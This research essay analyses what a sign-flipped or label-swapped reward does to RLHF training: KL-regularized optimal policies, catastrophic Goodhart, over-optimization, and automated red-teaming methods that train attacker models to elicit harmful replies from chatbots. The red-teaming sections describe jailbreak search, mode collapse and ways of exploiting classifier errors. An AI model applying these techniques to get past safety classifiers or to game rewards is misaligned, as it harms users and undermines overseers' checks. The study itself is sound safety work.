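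Studies of full-length answers find some of the same problems. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that reward models disagree systematically and that some favor short answers even when the question needs a detailed one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best models agree with human choices 94 percent of the time on RewardBench and 84 percent on its successor, yet may give quite different scores to equally good answers. If the same holds for equally bad answers, a search for the lowest score will choose among them by features that don't affect their quality.

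Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for fluent text that a reward model scores low. They started with a language model trained to give good, harmless answers. At each step, their program chose among the most likely next tokens, aiming to lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. They added the fluency term because minimizing the reward alone could make the text incoherent. The formula as printed favors unlikely tokens, presumably because of another misplaced sign. The search found answers that two other AI models rated good but the reward model scored below the bad answers to the same prompts.

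Fluent, normal-length text can therefore score low and still be good. The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers deliberately searched only among good answers. Their reward models were also fairly weak, choosing the right answer in only 63 and 69 percent of ordinary test pairs.

Evidence also comes from developers who train models on the lowest-scoring samples. A common method has a language model write several answers to each prompt, then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that performance stagnated or fell as the number of samples grew. They had expected more samples to help, since the best answer improves, but the rejected answer caused the problem. With 400 samples per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the highest and lowest scorers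 won 42.0 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, after a correction for length. When the researchers kept the highest of the 400 but used the lowest of only five samples as the rejected answer, the figure rose to 49.1 percent.

The rejected answers most useful for training scored about two standard deviations below the average, and lower-scoring ones were less useful. Pairing the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones gave the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The model may learn to avoid obvious mistakes without getting better at avoiding ordinary ones, so the reward model could still have scored the lowest answers correctly. The result suggests that the lowest-scoring answers differ in kind from ordinary bad ones, even when a language model wrote them without any pressure to score badly.

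## How the strength of the search changes the result

If the lowest-scoring of 400 answers differs in kind from the lowest-scoring of five, what a negated reward produces depends on how hard the optimizer searches. In training with a KL penalty, the weight β controls the strength of the search, and the optimal policy for any β has a simple formula.

### The policy that training aims for

For a given prompt, training on the negated reward maximizes

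average of [−r(y) − β · log(π(y) / ρ(y))] over responses y that the policy writes

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help. The expression in brackets must therefore have the same value, c, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(−r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β)

The last factor is the same for every response and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so

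π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(−r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the version for ordinary training, which has no minus sign in front of the score.

The first factor, ρ(y), is the probability that the reference model writes the response. If the reference model would never write a response, the policy won't either, however low the score. The second factor multiplies that probability by e (about 2.7) each time the score falls by β points. For a response that scores −5, the second factor is about 148 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.5, and 485 million at β = 0.25.

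Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior belief about what text looks like and the exponential factor as evidence. On this view, a policy trained on the negated reward is the reference model's distribution over texts, updated on evidence that the text scores badly. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains, physicists used the same formula much earlier to give the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature, with low-energy states favored. For the negated reward, the score corresponds to energy and β to temperature.

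### Four kinds of output

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a language model can produce only four kinds of output:

| Output | Reference probability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 0.98 | 0 |
| Explicit text | 0.01 | −5 |
| Plausible but dangerous advice | 0.01 | −1 |
| Gibberish | one in a billion | −12 |

The advice would do the most harm, but it sounds sensible, so the reward model barely marks it down. At β = 1, the formula gives ordinary text a weight of 0.98, explicit text 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, the advice 0.01 × 2.7 = 0.027, and gibberish 0.00016. Dividing each weight by their total of 2.49 gives the policy. The same calculation for other values of β gives this:

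| β | Ordinary | Explicit | Dangerous advice | Gibberish | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 11% | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 39% | 60% | 1.1% | under 0.01% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 89% | 0.03% | 11% | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 20.7 |

The same reward model with the same sign error can therefore produce mostly normal text, mostly obscenity or pure nonsense, depending on β, which developers choose for other reasons. As β falls, the output changes abruptly, with explicit text overtaking ordinary text at β = 1.09 and gibberish overtaking explicit text at β = 0.43. In general, a rarer output overtakes a more common one once its advantage in score, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, with rewards for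 correct answers, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the base model when β is small enough.

The dangerous advice makes up at most about 1.5 percent of the output at any β. When the penalty is strong, the policy mostly writes ordinary text, and when it is weak, the policy favors other text that scores lower than the advice.

Now suppose the reward model correctly scores the dangerous advice as harmful, at −8. The policy then gives that advice 92 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 0.5. So a more accurate reward model makes a sign error more dangerous. Gibberish still scores lower, though, and makes up 47 percent of the output at β = 0.25. The advice would dominate at every low β only if the score for gibberish were corrected too.

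### Value and error

It helps to write the score as two parts:

r(y) = v(y) + e(y)

The reward model's score r is v + e, where v is the value that people would assign with full information and e is the model's error. Maximizing −r therefore favors outputs that are bad and outputs that the reward model underrates. In the example, if the true value of the advice is −8, its original score of −1 includes an error of +7, which makes the search less likely to select it. If people would rate gibberish at −3 because it is merely useless, its score of −12 includes an error of −9, so most of its low score comes from the error.

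Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which value and error are independent and normally distributed:

expected value = average value + (score − average score) · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If errors have twice the standard deviation of values, the fraction is one fifth, and an output that scores ten points below average is on average only two points worse. The formula is symmetric, so it works for low scores as well as high ones. It also implies that a lower score always means a worse output on average, which would rule out the turn to gibberish. That turn needs errors of another kind.

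A constant error does no damage, because only the differences between scores matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the damage comes from errors that correlate with whatever optimization favors.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that in ordinary training it is safer for a reward model to score too low than too high, because the policy learns to produce whatever the model overrates. After a sign flip, the policy learns to produce whatever the model underrates. Yan and colleagues use a common precaution, training several reward estimates and mixing the main one with the most pessimistic, so that outputs on which the estimates disagree lose points. If a bug then negates the combined score, those outputs gain points, and training could push the policy further toward text that the reward models score unreliably.

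Such errors can arise even when raters make no mistakes. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, in which an ideal annotator always chose the correct response over two random others. The learned reward model still ended up far from the ideal reward model, which they attribute to gaps in the data and noise in training.

### Light and heavy tails

How far errors can mislead a search depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

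*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally writes something with an enormous reward.

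When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds at least ten points to the average and requires a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same ten points but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above t is instead e^(−t), which is light-tailed, reaching either of those chances requires about ten nats.

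Such a policy almost always acts like the reference model, and its rare very high scores are mostly errors, so its true value can stay about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and output quality has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

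The mathematics also applies when the reward's sign is flipped. Both results hold with −r, −v and −e in place of reward, value and error, but the good and bad outcomes are swapped. If the reward model's errors have a heavy lower tail, a policy can reach extremely low scores while its output stays about as good as before. If value and error are independent and have light lower tails, and outputs can be arbitrarily bad, weakening the penalty makes the policy's output worse without limit. This second case formalizes the prediction that the search finds what people would judge worst.

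Neither result establishes which case holds for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but the tests focused on high rewards. The only hint about the low end is a left skew, meaning that low scores trailed off further than high ones. Starling's scores for random tokens had a slight right skew, as did the single-token scores that Christian and colleagues collected. This difference makes sense if random text is mostly bad and a chat model's text is mostly acceptable with a few failures. The chat model's text is the better guide because the formula for the policy depends on what the reference model writes.

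The penalty can fail even when the score has a light tail. For data in which the chosen answer is the best of four samples and the rejected one is random, the ideal score is a constant plus 3 log F, where F is the share of ordinary answers that an answer beats. Ordinary training multiplies the reference probability by F^(3/β), and at β = 1 the average answer then beats 80 percent of ordinary ones. Training on the negated score multiplies it by F^(−3/β). For any β of 3 or less, these weights grow so fast near F = 0 that their total is infinite. A β that mildly restrains ordinary training would then not stop the policy from going all the way to the very worst answer. Real reward models are trained on too few terrible answers to learn this ideal score, so the difference between the two kinds of training is probably smaller in practice.

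The assumption that errors are independent of value looks more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which outputs of middling value have large errors and all others have none. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, however long the search continues. Negated rewards may be close to this case if reward models make their largest errors on strange text that people would find useless but not especially terrible.

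### Three ways to search

The simplest way to use a negated reward is to draw N responses from the reference model and keep the one with the lowest score. This raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of N. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that in the usual version, which keeps the highest-scoring response, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 3.6 nats for 100 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so it also holds when the reward is negated.

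This method uses only the order of the scores, so the four-output example turns out differently. With 100 samples, it returns explicit text 63 percent of the time, dangerous advice 23 percent and ordinary text 13 percent. Dangerous advice is much more common than under a KL penalty because, although it scores only one point below ordinary text, the method picks it whenever the batch contains nothing that scores lower. The 23 percent is too high, since real ordinary texts vary in score and some would fall below the advice. Gibberish would make up half the output only with about 700 million samples.

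Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing, so it can move much further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-N sampling it grows with the logarithm of N. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy writes. In a run that scores two million outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, the reference model would have a 0.2 percent chance of producing the one-in-a-billion gibberish even once. The formula predicts gibberish at β = 0.25, but a real run would probably settle on explicit text unless some intermediate kind of output led the policy from explicit text to gibberish.

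Training speed also depends on the spread of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives similar scores to everything a policy is likely to write, training is slow, even if the ranking is perfect. The minimum time to gain a fixed amount of reward scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies it by ten. Negating the scores doesn't change their variance, and the KL penalty has no effect on the first step, so flipping the sign exactly reverses that step. After that, the two runs should differ. Scores crowd together at the low end, so a policy trained on the negated reward would probably slow down as it got there.

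The third method is the gradient search that Christian and colleagues used, which ignores the reference model. Kwa and colleagues used a faster version to search for high-reward strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average reward, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about one in 10^582. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points and have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

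That is about ten nats per token. If the code strings that Christian and colleagues found at the low end are equally improbable, a policy that always wrote one particular 20-token string would have a KL of about 200 nats. To offset the KL penalty, the string would have to score 20 points lower than the alternatives at β = 0.1, but only 0.2 points lower at β = 0.001. Those strings scored about seven points below the worst single words, so whether the policy learns to produce nonsense depends heavily on β and on whether such strings are ever sampled during training.

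The form of the penalty also matters. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) notes that robot planners use the same exponential formula when they sample many possible movements and weight them by reward. It also cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of π(y)/ρ(y), while a chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it penalizes very improbable outputs far more. In the four-output example, explicit text reaches half the output when the chi-squared weight falls to about 0.05, but gibberish doesn't until the weight falls to about seven billionths. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding values of β are 1.1 and 0.4. A chi-squared penalty would thus nearly eliminate nonsense from a run with the wrong sign, leaving more fluent text that people actually dislike.

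### Over-optimization

In ordinary training, a score can keep improving after the quality of the output has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this over-optimization. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against those, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL, it followed

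- d · (a − b·d) when keeping the best of n samples
- d · (a − b·log d) in reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given KL and acted much like stopping early.

With the sign flipped, over-optimization should make the output worse at first and then less bad. In the four-output example, suppose the true value of explicit text matches its score of −5, while the advice has a true value of −8 and gibberish −3. The average true value then falls from −0.1 for the reference model to −3.1 at β = 1 and −4.8 at β = 0.5, the most harmful setting, before rising to −3.0 at β = 0.25, where all the output is gibberish. Gao and colleagues didn't run their experiment with the sign flipped, so this pattern is a prediction, and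 it may not always appear. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Later work also found over-optimization in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates of models trained this way, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same degradation at high KL.

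Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most complete measurements so far in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This held for both best-of-N selection and the exponential formula. It also held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking.

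Their theory explains the pattern with a simple model in which the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of those values, K the KL, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the same bound limits how much damage a negated reward can do. At a KL of 10 nats, the policy's average output can be at most 4.5 standard deviations worse than the reference model's. With 100,000 comparisons the limit is 4.9, even if p is 1 and there is no KL penalty, and ten times as much data raises it only to 5.4. These limits depend on the normal distribution, which describes the quality of chatbot answers reasonably well but would be a poor description of actions whose consequences include rare disasters.

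### Small changes that reverse the direction of training

A sign error reverses every update, but even a reward model with the correct sign gets the direction of some updates wrong. Many current algorithms draw a group of responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each response's score. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the signs of these differences with those from a gold model and found that wrong signs became more common as training went on. As KL grew, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50 percent. At 50 percent, the negated score would be no better at identifying bad text than the original score is at identifying good text.

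Ono and colleagues also calculated how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign for a given response:

smallest change = |score − group average| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

The features are the numbers the network computes just before the last layer. When this change was small, the sign was more likely to disagree with the gold model's. The method gives such responses less weight, or even a negative weight. When a 1-billion-parameter model summarized online posts, the method raised its win rate against human-written summaries from 21 to 60 percent. At β = 0.001, however, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

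On a test of general instructions, ordinary training with the correct sign lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 38 to 27 percent. Over-optimization alone can therefore cause some of the same harm as a sign error.

These measurements cover policies trained for high scores. At the low end, scores are close together, so a response's score would usually be close to the group average, and a slight change to the reward model could reverse many of the updates. Two training runs with the same sign error and nearly identical reward models might then produce quite different kinds of bad text. Fresh human labels, which the GPT-2 run probably had, could reduce this instability and steer the policy away from nonsense.

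## Why searches for harmful output repeat themselves

Two training runs with the same sign error might produce different kinds of bad text, but each would probably settle on one kind and repeat it. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this narrowing to a few near-identical outputs. The best evidence of how it affects searches for harmful output comes from automated red-teaming.

### One model asks, another answers

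Automated red-teaming trains an attacker model to write questions that get a target chatbot to give answers a classifier flags as harmful. The attacker is the policy, and the classifier's harm estimate acts as a negated reward. Unlike a policy trained with a sign error, the attacker is rewarded for another model's answers, so it can't find anything worse than what the target will write.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* set the pattern for later work. The researchers had a 280-billion-parameter language model write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. Without any training, 18,444 of the questions drew offensive replies. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on those questions and then continued with reinforcement learning. If p is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward was

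reward = −log(1 − p)

Under this formula, raising p from 90 to 99 percent adds as much reward as raising it from zero to 90.

At the weakest of the three KL penalties tested, which raised the success rate above 40 percent, 78 percent of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. It had already written questions like this before reinforcement learning, so the training mostly made it repeat one of its many earlier successes. In the published replies that mention invisibility, the chatbot talks about spying on people and getting away with things, which is objectionable but far from the worst thing a chatbot could write.

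In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller models. Their best attacker drew offensive replies 69 percent of the time, and 83 percent of its lines contained the same sexual word. That word was already common in the questions they had used to fine-tune the attacker before reinforcement learning. A second attacker, fine-tuned on more varied questions, kept its output varied but drew offensive replies only 4 percent of the time. They note that the sexual questions did not help find gender bias or racial prejudice.

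The original researchers also compared their automated attackers with people paid by an earlier project to provoke chatbots. Of the people's 2,598 opening questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the questions from any automated method. With a stronger KL penalty, the trained attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as the human ones.

The two approaches also exposed different failures. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies most likely to come with an offensive rating, 37 never appeared in the human data. The automated methods produced far more questions, which may explain part of the difference. The search found new ways to trigger the classifier, but the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from people's earlier provocations in the same human data set.

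### Why one output is enough

Suppose the attacker can write only three questions, A, B and C, and the classifier gives the replies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A, and likewise for the others, the average reward is

0.9 · π(A) + 0.8 · π(B) + 0.3 · π(C)

This expression is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point from B to A adds 0.001 to the average, whether the policy writes A 1 percent of the time or 98 percent. The average is therefore highest when the policy always writes A. If B also scored 0.9, moving probability between A and B would not change the average, and always writing A would still be optimal. So always writing a single highest-scoring output is optimal, and the objective does not reward variety.

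The alternative is to write each question with a probability proportional to its reward. The scores add up to 2.0, so A gets 0.9/2.0, or 45 percent. Researchers often raise the scores to a power first, which favors the highest ones more strongly:

| Question | Score | Maximizing the average | In proportion to the score | In proportion to the score to the 10th power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
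| A | 0.9 | 100% | 45% | 76% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| C | 0.3 | 0% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| Average score | | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Proportional sampling lowers the average score by 0.13 and keeps all three questions in use. At the 50th power, A's share is back above 99 percent, so proportional sampling can also collapse if the power is high enough.

A KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear, but a weak one preserves little variety. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy produces A 22,000 times as often as B, even if the reference model produces them equally often.

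The same reasoning applies to a reward model with the wrong sign. It would help explain why the flipped GPT-2 run produced only one kind of text. It also means the explicit text may have scored only slightly lower than some other kind that disappeared during training.

### How the narrowing starts

The linearity argument describes where training ends up if it runs to completion. Real runs stop earlier, and the model learns only from the outputs it samples. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) points out that once an attacker has found a few questions that work, training reinforces those rather than others that would work equally well.

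Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this process in three runs. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and each attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. After every second update of the attacker, Tava trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava measured variety by converting attacks on the same request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and averaging the distances between them.

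Over 24 updates, this spread fell by 37 to 39 percent, while the share of test requests on which the first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63 percent of successes near the end of training did. In two runs the spread rose well above its starting level before it fell, and in one run several approaches were still in use at the end. Attacks also got longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the spread fell by about 30 percent.

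Attacks can narrow even when the target is not learning to block most of the attacker's approaches. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a run with an unchanged target to one where the target kept learning. The attacks narrowed sooner with the unchanged target, and by the end both runs had lost about the same amount of variety. From the first update onward, the successful attacks were also more alike than the full set of attacks.

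In those two runs, a single four-word opening eventually appeared in 80 to 92 percent of attacks. Attacks with that opening succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, but training made them less likely. Training compares each attack with the group average, so an attack that succeeds 50 percent of the time scores poorly when most of the others succeed 60 percent of the time. The linearity argument predicts this pattern, although Tava ran each condition only once and most of these analyses were exploratory.

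In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker with and without a reward for variety, which it received when the prompts in a batch had different embeddings. With this reward, the attacker raised the share of toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, from under 1 percent to 31 percent. Without it, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the resulting text was toxic. In a second experiment, aimed at making GPT-3 write false statements, the attacker without the variety reward wrote the same prompt 61 times out of 100.

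The linearity argument doesn't fully explain the toxicity result, since a policy that never succeeds can't have found the best prompt. The policy may have become stuck early, or it may have exploited an error in the classifier that supplied the reward, which differed from the one Casper and colleagues used to measure toxicity.

### Rewarding variety

The most direct remedy is a novelty bonus. Hong and colleagues gave their attacker extra reward for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. The reward for a question then falls each time it is repeated, so always writing the same one is no longer optimal. Against three small target models, the bonus increased variety without reducing the share of toxic replies. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more random sampling worked as well.

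*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a novelty bonus based on comparing each question with the average of all earlier ones becomes less effective as the history grows, because one more repetition barely changes the average. The attacker can then find one unusual kind of question and keep writing it. The paper instead compares each question with its 16 nearest neighbors in the history.

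An attacker can also satisfy a variety measure without trying anything new. *PIPETTE* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. It reports that attackers earned diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of attacks from outside the training run stopped improving. The researchers then rewarded strategies that the attacker had not yet used. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term improved success on unfamiliar tasks in one setup but made training collapse when added to the setup that had worked best without it. The researchers could not explain the collapse.

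Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used proportional sampling instead. They trained the attacker as a GFlowNet, or generative flow network, a type of model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Their target distribution was

π(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/β) · ρ(x)^(1/γ)

where p(x) is the classifier's score for the reply to question x, ρ(x) is the probability that the reference model writes the question, and β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. At γ = 1, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β would in theory reach the same policy, if its reward were log p(x). The practical advantage therefore seems to come from how a GFlowNet is able to learn: it can train on stored questions from earlier in the run and on deliberately more random samples.

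GFlowNet training alone was not enough against targets with safety training, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They collected every question that had passed minimum standards for harmfulness and fluency, then retrained the original attacker on all of them equally. With Google's Gemma-2b-it as the target, 1,024 questions from each attacker gave these results:

| Attacker | Success on the original target | Success on ten other models |
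| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% on all ten |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet with the second stage | 85% | 23–77% |

The first attacker had the highest success rate, but its questions were almost identical and exploited a weakness that nine of the ten other models didn't share.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, made this kind of training more stable. To learn probabilities proportional to reward, the older method has to estimate the total reward of every possible text. In the three-question example the total is 2.0, but for real text nobody can calculate it, and bad estimates destabilize training. Kwon and colleagues avoid the total by comparing two outputs at a time:

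loss = [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

If questions A and B have rewards R of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is zero when the policy writes A 1.125 times (0.9/0.8) as often as B. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because random variation in the target's replies could explain the difference.

Gibberish was another problem. The classifier often gave it a score of 0.2 to 0.3, and without a fluency restriction, neither the old method nor the new one found any successful attacks. One reason may be that there is so much gibberish that sampling in proportion to reward can favor it even when each string scores poorly. For example, if 1,000 nonsense strings with a score of 0.2 joined the three questions, they would contribute 200 to the total reward and the questions only 2, so a policy that sampled in exact proportion would write nonsense 99 percent of the time. Kwon and colleagues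 gave no reward to text whose least likely tokens were too improbable under the reference model. In the old method, replacing the usual reference-model factor with this filter raised the number of distinct successful attacks from 14 to 67.

Their main comparison used 1,024 attacks per method, averaged over three trials:

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
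| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming, which fills a fixed grid of styles and topics | 66% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained elsewhere | 7% | 75 |

Three of these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, yet one found 3 distinct attacks and another found 134. Jailbreak-R1 had the lowest success rate, but nearly all of its successes were distinct. The counts depend on how similar two texts must be to count as the same attack.

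A second test didn't depend on that cutoff. Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the attacks each method had found, then attacked it again. When the target had been trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the older GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03 percent of the time. When it had been trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 23 percent of the time, so the new method had evidently found weaknesses that the old one had missed.

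### What a high score measures

A classifier's score is a probability, so a score of 0.96 means the classifier is confident that the text is harmful, not that the text is very harmful. A crude insult might score 0.99, and subtly dangerous medical advice 0.6. The reward formula from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* would give the insult about five times the reward of the advice. Maximizing such a score favors harm that is easy to recognize, which fits the prediction that a negated reward leads to whatever raters penalized most visibly.

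Zhao and colleagues therefore treat scores such as 0.96 and 0.83 as equally good. Their attacker has to keep its average score above a threshold, and beyond that its reward depends only on variety and fluency-related terms. They also rescored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. The success rate of an attacker that simply maximized the score dropped sharply, while their attacker's rate fell less. Some of the score-maximizing attacker's apparent success had come from quirks of the classifier used to train it.

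Some published successes contain no obvious harm. Hong and colleagues report 196 questions that drew toxic replies from Llama 2, a Meta chatbot with extensive safety training. The four examples in the body of their paper are polite and rather confused. In one, the chatbot explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier rates the reply 94 percent likely to be toxic. In another, rated 51 percent, it denies that college football is a real activity. The other successes may include toxic replies, but these four look like classifier errors. When Lee and colleagues tried a novelty bonus against the same chatbot with a different classifier, no question scored above 0.2. Their setup differed in other ways too, so the change of classifier may not fully explain the result.

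Casper and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a classifier on an existing collection of true and false claims. The attacker learned to elicit text that this classifier labeled false 95 percent of the time, but the text was not especially likely to be untrue. Much of it was toxic or described violent events without making a claim that could be true or false. They got better results after people labeled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, with the option to mark a statement as neither true nor false.

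### Whether variety finds worse harms

The main results in these experiments are success rates, counts and distances between texts. None of them measures how severe the harms are, so it is still largely untested whether more varied searches find worse harms.

A more varied search is probably more likely to find the most severe harms. Suppose 100 kinds of harm set off a classifier and their severity is unrelated to their scores. A search that returns three of them has a 3 percent chance of including the most severe, and a search that returns 60 has a 60 percent chance. A threshold like Zhao and colleagues' should help further, because the search would no longer favor a mild harm with a high score over a severe one with a middling score. But a harm that the classifier doesn't detect still receives almost no reward, however severe it is. A varied search might find it by chance, but the experiment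 would record a failure.

Limited evidence suggests that new kinds of harm tend to appear when researchers change the detector. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* first checked a chatbot's replies to its half a million untrained questions with an offensiveness classifier, which was not designed to detect copying. It then searched the same replies for runs of at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data and found 1,709 replies that contained them.

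Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that finding new kinds of attacks depends on both a varied search and a classifier that covers them. When they switched to a classifier that covered more topics, their more varied attacker found attacks related to cybersecurity for the first time. The less varied attackers used the same new classifier but kept producing much the same attacks as before.

A classifier can sometimes generalize beyond its training examples. Casper and colleagues' attacker elicited political text that their improved classifier labeled false, although the false statements in the classifier's training data included almost nothing about politics. The attacker had found a new topic for falsehoods, but some of the published text is too garbled to be clearly false, and the experiment did not measure how much harm the text would do.

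## Inverting the labels instead of the score

In the GPT-2 accident and the red-teaming experiments, an optimizer searched for text that a reward model or classifier had learned to mark as bad. When the labels are swapped instead, the optimizer maximizes the score as intended, but the reward model has learned to give high scores to the wrong answers.

Swapping every label in unlimited data would have the same effect as flipping the sign of the reward model's score. But retraining the model on a small swapped set reverses only its preferences about whatever differs between the two answers in each pair, plus whatever the network generalizes from that difference.

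### What cancels within a pair

Take an invented reward model that looks at two qualities, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

r = 4 · fluency + 3 · soundness

Now retrain it on pairs of fluent answers, one sound and one harmful, with the harmful one marked as chosen. The gap that enters the loss is

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = 4 · (1 − 1) + 3 · (0 − 1) = −3

Fluency cancels, so the loss gives no reason to change its weight. Training lowers the weight on soundness instead, say from 3 to −3:

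| Output | Original score | Negated score | Score after retraining on swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent, sound advice | 7 | −7 | 1 |
| Fluent, harmful advice | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

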